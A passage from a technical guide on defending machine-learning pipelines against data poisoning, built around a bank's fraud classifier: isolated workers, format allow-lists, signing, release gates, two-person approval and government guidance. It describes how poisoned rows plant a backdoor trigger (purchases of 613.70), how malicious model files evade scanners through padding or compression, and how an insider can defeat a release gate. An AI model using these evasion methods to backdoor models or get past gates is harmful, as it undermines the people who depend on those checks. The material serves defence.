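Isolation is the most general of these defences because it does not depend on recognising the attack. If Hugging Face's worker had held no secrets, the HDF5 files would have disclosed much less. The HDF Group's *Release of HDF5 2.2.0 and Two August Events (Newsletter #210)* lists fixes for ordinary memory errors that a malicious file could trigger, so isolation is worthwhile even for a program that refuses external references.

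Code in an isolated worker can still falsify the worker's output. Suppose the bank used one worker for both the public merchant list and its own transactions. Malicious code in the merchant list could add purchases of 613.70 to the transactions, and any hash taken afterwards would cover the false rows. The bank should therefore start a new worker for each source and discard it after the job. The workers must not share a writable cache, because a shared cache was the weakness in the TanStack compromise. Starting the extra workers adds some delay, but that matters little for a nightly job.

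A format allow-list costs less to run and would suit the bank well, because its exports are simple tables. The list should specify permitted features as well as file types. The HDF5 files used against Hugging Face were valid, so a rule that checked only the file type would have accepted them. A rule for GGUF can be exact, since the header shows where the last tensor ends. The rule can reject any file that has more than a little padding after that point.

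Scanners that look for known malware are the weakest defence. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* describes two models from February 2025 that evaded Hugging Face's pickle scanner with an unusual compression method. Ali's malicious model triggered a warning, but anyone could still download it. In November 2026, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the Mir2k files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). One file had half a megabyte of filler after the program to evade scanners that read only the end, and the other contained a compressed copy of the program. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, KIberblick noted, and many language models are larger.

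Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, checks the file's structure and template instead. It can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data, leaving the weights unchanged. The rebuilt file has a different hash, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. A company that uses the rebuilt file should verify the original first, then sign the new one itself and record both hashes. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old, and advised users to read its code and run it in isolation.

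## Combining the controls in one pipeline

An isolated worker can convert a file safely and still pass on poisoned rows. The bank therefore needs several controls, and their order matters. For example, a count of repeated amounts exposes the fraud ring only if it runs after the currency conversion.

### From the nightly export to a trained model

Suppose the payment processor's export arrives at 01:00 and goes into a quarantine folder that no training job can read. The bank verifies the processor's signature before any program parses the file, because a malicious file can exploit the program that opens it. A fresh worker without credentials then converts the export to Parquet, and a separate service hashes and signs the result. The bank keeps the hashes of both files so that an auditor can repeat the conversion later.

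NSA guidance recommends a similar order. It advises organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, to sign it on entry, and not to store suspicious data. The bank should probably disregard that last point and leave the rejected rows in quarantine, because they may be its only evidence of who attacked it.

The bank commits the converted table as a versioned snapshot and holds it for a day so it can compare the labels with the next day's and catch the investigator's midnight edit. It checks the content of both the raw export and the finished feature table, which contains the values the model will receive. The feature code comes from a pinned commit that a second programmer has approved. The feature job records its scaling values, library versions and random seed, along with the two source rows of every artificial fraud. Training runs on attested hardware,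 and because the classifier is small, the bank also repeats the run with a program of its own.

The table lists these controls with attackers from the bank's example.

| Control | An attacker it stops | An attacker it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine at intake | Someone at the payment processor who hides a command in the export | A database administrator who edits the table after intake |
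| Reference hash and signature | The same administrator | Someone at the processor who changes amounts before signing |
| Versioned snapshot | The investigator who changes four labels after the snapshot | The investigator who enters false labels from the start |
| Content checks | A fraud ring that repeats an unusual amount such as 613.70 | A ring that chooses 9.99, a popular subscription price |
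| Reviewed feature code | The employee who adds a line discarding one merchant's frauds | The author of an open-source package that the code imports |
| Recorded transformations | A data scientist who picks a random seed to suit an attack | The fraud ring, whose rows go through every step correctly |
| Attested training | A person with a login to the training machine who swaps the table | A developer of the training library, whose code is part of the approved program |
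| Release gate | A thief with an engineer's password who swaps the model file | The thief whose small purchases nobody reports |

The snapshot and the recorded transformations give the bank something to compare but don't block anybody by themselves, so the bank has to make the comparison before it releases the model.

A ring that buys at 9.99 gets past all eight controls. The bank has only less certain methods against that ring, such as grouping purchases by card or adjusting the training settings.

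### The release gate

A release gate is a program that decides whether a model may go into service. It should check each model against a list of the evidence the bank requires and block the model if anything is missing. Checking only that the pipeline's jobs succeeded is not enough. In the TanStack compromise, the attacker's code published packages from a job whose tests had failed. The bank should therefore give its release-signing key only to the gate and configure the scoring servers to reject any model not signed with that key.

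For the fraud classifier, the list might contain:

- the processor's signature on each export, and the hash of the converted table
- the snapshot's identifier and the result of the next-day comparison
- the content-check results for the raw export and the feature table
- the approved commit of the feature code, with the versions of its packages
- the scaling values, the random seed and the records of artificial frauds
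- the training attestation and the result of the repeated run
- the test results, broken down by terminal, merchant and amount

The breakdown helps compare the new model with the previous one on the same test data. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends this comparison, along with a plan for rolling back to an earlier version. The comparison would show if a new model had stopped catching fraud at one terminal, but it would probably miss the 613.70 backdoor.

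When the gate blocks a model, the old one stays in service, which is safe only if the old one is sound. Suppose the bank discovers the 613.70 backdoor and retrains the model without the ring's rows. If the attestation service is down that night, the gate blocks the repaired model, and thieves can keep using the backdoor. An attacker could cause the same delay by deleting a single attestation.

The bank needs an exception procedure for such cases. Two named people could approve a single release, give their reasons in the log, and set a deadline for supplying the missing evidence. Without a deadline, staff will probably use the exception whenever the gate is inconvenient.

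### When one person controls the data, the hash and the signing rule

If somebody else holds the signing key, an engineer who replaces both the feature table and its reference hash still fails the signature check. But an engineer who can also edit the signing rule, which is the list of keys that the gate accepts, can add a new key and sign the altered table's hash with it. The table then passes every check without the engineer stealing a key or breaking any cryptography, and the engineer can remove the new key after the model's release.

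An append-only log makes this visible because it keeps the entries for the new hash, the added key and the key's removal. But the log doesn't prevent the release. It helps only if someone outside the engineer's team keeps its earlier root hashes and reads it, and it helps most if they read it before the thieves start spending.

Two-person approval can prevent the attack, because a new key has no effect until a colleague approves it. The bank should apply this first to the signing rule. The list of accepted keys may change only a few times a year, so the colleague can check each request carefully. If the bank required a second approval for every nightly feature table, people would soon approve the tables without checking them.

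Anyone who can switch off the approval system or create a second account can evade it, so the bank should put those powers under the same two-person rule. Even then, two employees working together can approve anything, and so can an attacker who has stolen two employees' passwords.

Software accounts need the same separation. If the cleaning, feature and training jobs share one account, malicious code in any of them can do everything the others can. In a draft outline of security controls, NIST (2026) suggested giving training pipelines, scoring services and monitoring programs separate identities, and restricting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The bank's feature job could then read the cleaned table and write the feature table, but not access the reference hashes.

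A team of three can't separate every duty. It should at least keep the signing rule away from anyone who can edit the data.

### When an old check can count for a new model

Running every check for every release takes time, so many teams reuse results from earlier releases. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla worked out when this is safe. In their design, each check produces a signed record, and the gate accepts an old record only if it meets six conditions:

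1. The signing key is one that the policy authorises for that particular check.
2. The rules for the check are the same as before, including its declared inputs, its permitted signers and how long a result lasts.
3. The model has the same intended use, setting and risk level.
4. The record lists exactly the declared inputs, and their hashes match those of the model now up for release.
5. The record has not expired.
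6. The result was a pass.

The model must also belong to the policy currently in force, and every mandatory check needs a valid record. The gate determines which checks are mandatory without using the output of the planner, a separate program that selects which checks to run again. A faulty planner can therefore delay a release but can't let through a model that lacks a valid record for a mandatory check.

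They compared this gate with two simpler ones. The first released a model if it passed every check the planner had scheduled. The second required a signed pass for each mandatory check but did not verify who had signed it or which files it described. Of nine manipulations and faults, the first gate stopped one, the second stopped three, and the full gate stopped eight. In one case, the team that built the model signed its own passing result for a robustness test. Both simpler gates accepted the result, but the full gate blocked it because the team's key was not authorised for that test. Because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla designed both the gate and the attacks, the score shows that the rules work as intended but does not show that the gate would withstand an inventive attacker.

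All three gates failed in the ninth case, in which a check depended on a file that nobody had declared. Let D be the declared inputs of a check and D\* everything that can change its result. Reuse is safe only if

D\* ⊆ D,

meaning that every real input is on the declared list. The check must also give the same result whenever its inputs are the same. If a file is in D\* but not in D, somebody can change it and every recorded hash will still match.

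Suppose the bank has a leakage test that confirms the terminal risk score uses its seven-day delay. The test declares "features.py" as an input, but the delay is set in "windows.py", which "features.py" imports. A programmer removes the delay from "windows.py". The test's earlier pass still has a valid signature, a current date and a matching hash for "features.py", so the gate accepts it, and the bank releases a model with the fault that the test was meant to find. An insider who knew which files were undeclared could put a malicious change in one of them.

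### How often declarations are incomplete

To find out how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public DVC pipelines. They treated each processing step as a check and its output as the evidence. For each commit, they worked out which steps DVC would rerun and compared the result with a list of the code and settings each step actually used. They compiled the list by tracing each script's imports and the configuration files it named.

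DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of the step executions that rerunning everything would have required, but it reused an out-of-date result in 3.3% of commits. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. In the latest version of the pipelines, 54% of the steps that ran a Python script failed to list at least one local code file they depended on.

Most of the omissions did no harm. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 of the affected commits by hand and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36, but the change would plausibly have altered the output in only 14. One of the 14 changed an evaluation measure, and another restored a text-cleaning step. From this sample, they estimated that about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that might have differed in a fresh run.

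Evaluation steps were the worst affected, with 4.9% of their reused results out of date, compared with 2.0% for data preparation. This matters because a release gate depends most on evaluation results.

The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes the pipeline behind its initial home valuations, had this problem. In January 2024 a programmer corrected a line of the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 when it should have stopped them from falling below 1. The maintainers had not declared the script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old evaluation results. In the replay, results were out of date in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers declared the scripts in August 2024, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards.

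The 714 pipelines include many course and personal projects, so a bank's rate could be higher or lower. The true rate for these pipelines is probably above 3.3%, because import tracing misses code that a script loads using a name it computes at run time.

### The cost of failing closed

A system fails closed if it blocks or repeats work in uncertain cases. Under the fail-closed rule, the replay reran every step if a commit changed a code, settings or environment file that no step had declared. The table compares this rule with the others. "Environment" means the files that specify software versions, which can affect every step.

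| When to run a step again | Share of steps run | Commits with out-of-date results, code and settings | The same, counting the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every commit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| When a declared input changes (DVC) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also when imported code changes | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also when the environment changes | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Everything, after any undeclared change (fail-closed) | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

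Failing closed therefore required more than three times as many executions as DVC's rule. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla counted executions rather than hours, and the delay to a release depends on how long each step takes. If all the steps together took ten hours and each was equally long, an average release would wait 1.7 hours under DVC's rule, 2.6 hours with imported code and the environment included, and 5.5 hours under the fail-closed rule. The gate itself adds almost no delay, since it verified nine records in under half a millisecond in 95% of trials.

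Tracking imports and the environment gives the same result as failing closed for half the work, but this comparison overstates its advantage because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla used the same import tracing to decide which results were out of date. An insider could hide a dependency from the tracing by loading a file under a computed name. The fail-closed rule would still rerun everything if no step had declared that file.

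Random spot checks are a weaker substitute. If the bank reruns a share ρ of its reused checks, an undeclared input that affects n releases goes unnoticed with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With ρ at 10%, this is about 35% after ten releases. In the replay, rerunning a tenth of the reused steps and declaring each missing input once it was found reduced the number of commits with out-of-date results by at most 22%. Tracking all imports after the first discovery reduced it by up to 55%.

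The bank's fraud classifier is quick to train and test, so the bank can avoid the problem by running every check for every release. Reuse makes more sense for a large model whose evaluation takes days. For that model, the bank could track imports and the environment for routine releases and fail closed when a change touches feature code.

### Government guidance

In May 2025, NSA and its partner agencies published non-binding joint guidance that includes its own fail-closed rule. If the training database fails its certificate check when a training run opens it, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database. NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. A supplier could still certify a dataset that included the fraud ring's purchases, because nobody knows about them.

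Some of NSA's advice is outdated or needs qualifying. NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples, but the 250-document study, published five months later, found that the amount of clean data made little difference. NSA also suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, the natural change of data over time, and abrupt ones an attack. But if an attacker added a few poisoned rows each week, the change would look like drift. NSA lists normalisation among the ways to reduce the effect of outliers, although min-max scaling is sensitive to them.

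NIST, the US standards agency, has published several relevant documents, none of which is binding on a private bank. NIST (2025) catalogues attacks on machine learning and the known defences. It describes removing suspicious rows first and then protecting the cleaned dataset with provenance and integrity attestation. It also notes that such cleaning is less effective against stealthy poisoning, and that attackers who control the training code or its settings remain hard to stop. Its real examples of poisoning include Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all three, people fed bad samples to a system that kept learning after release. The bank's classifier also keeps learning after release, because the bank retrains it on new payments.

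NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) covers a different kind of model from the bank's, but one of its practices would still suit the bank. According to the summary in ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST SP 800-218A*, developers should analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using them, and track their provenance where they know it.

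The draft outline of January 2026 is the closest match, because it deals with predictive models such as fraud classifiers. It proposes that organisations should not deploy a model that misses their own quality targets, and that a system's recorded baseline should include its data and pipeline configurations. It also lists integrity and provenance controls as candidates for inclusion. NIST had planned a full public draft by the middle of 2026, but the January outline was still the latest version on the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, when NIST last updated it on 20 October. That update mainly announced the project's new name, which follows an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

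### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its security rules cover only some systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must also have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data and pre-trained components.

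The European Union postponed these duties in an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank might argue that ordinary retraining is not a change of design.

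These rules probably won't apply to the bank's fraud classifier. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, the exemption applies when fraud detection is the system's main purpose.

If the bank also used its terminal risk score in a credit model to decide who gets a loan, that model would be high-risk. The bank would then have a legal reason to protect a feature it had built for an exempt system.

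Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". The corrupt investigator is an employee with permission to edit labels, so the phrase does not obviously cover the attack. The separate provision on data poisoning does not specify the attacker, and the bank would be unwise to assume that it excludes insiders.

### What the documents leave out about features

Article 15 mentions training data and pre-trained components, but not the code that turns data into features. NSA advises organisations to secure their preprocessing against tampering, but does not describe how to test the preprocessing code. It classes its example of a unit changing from miles to kilometres upstream as drift, not attack. NIST's draft refers to pipeline configurations, so an auditor could ask about scaling or resizing, but the draft gives no standard for judging the answer.

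None of these documents sets rules for choosing features, limiting the influence of one extreme value, picking a safe resizing method or keeping calculations the same in training and live use. A bank could follow every document and still run its only content check before the currency conversion.

The bank has to write such rules into its own gate. The gate could block any model whose final feature table has not been through the content checks, or whose live feature values differ from values recomputed from the raw transactions. It could also require a test to check that every value in a training row was already available when the customer paid. That test should list "windows.py" among its inputs.
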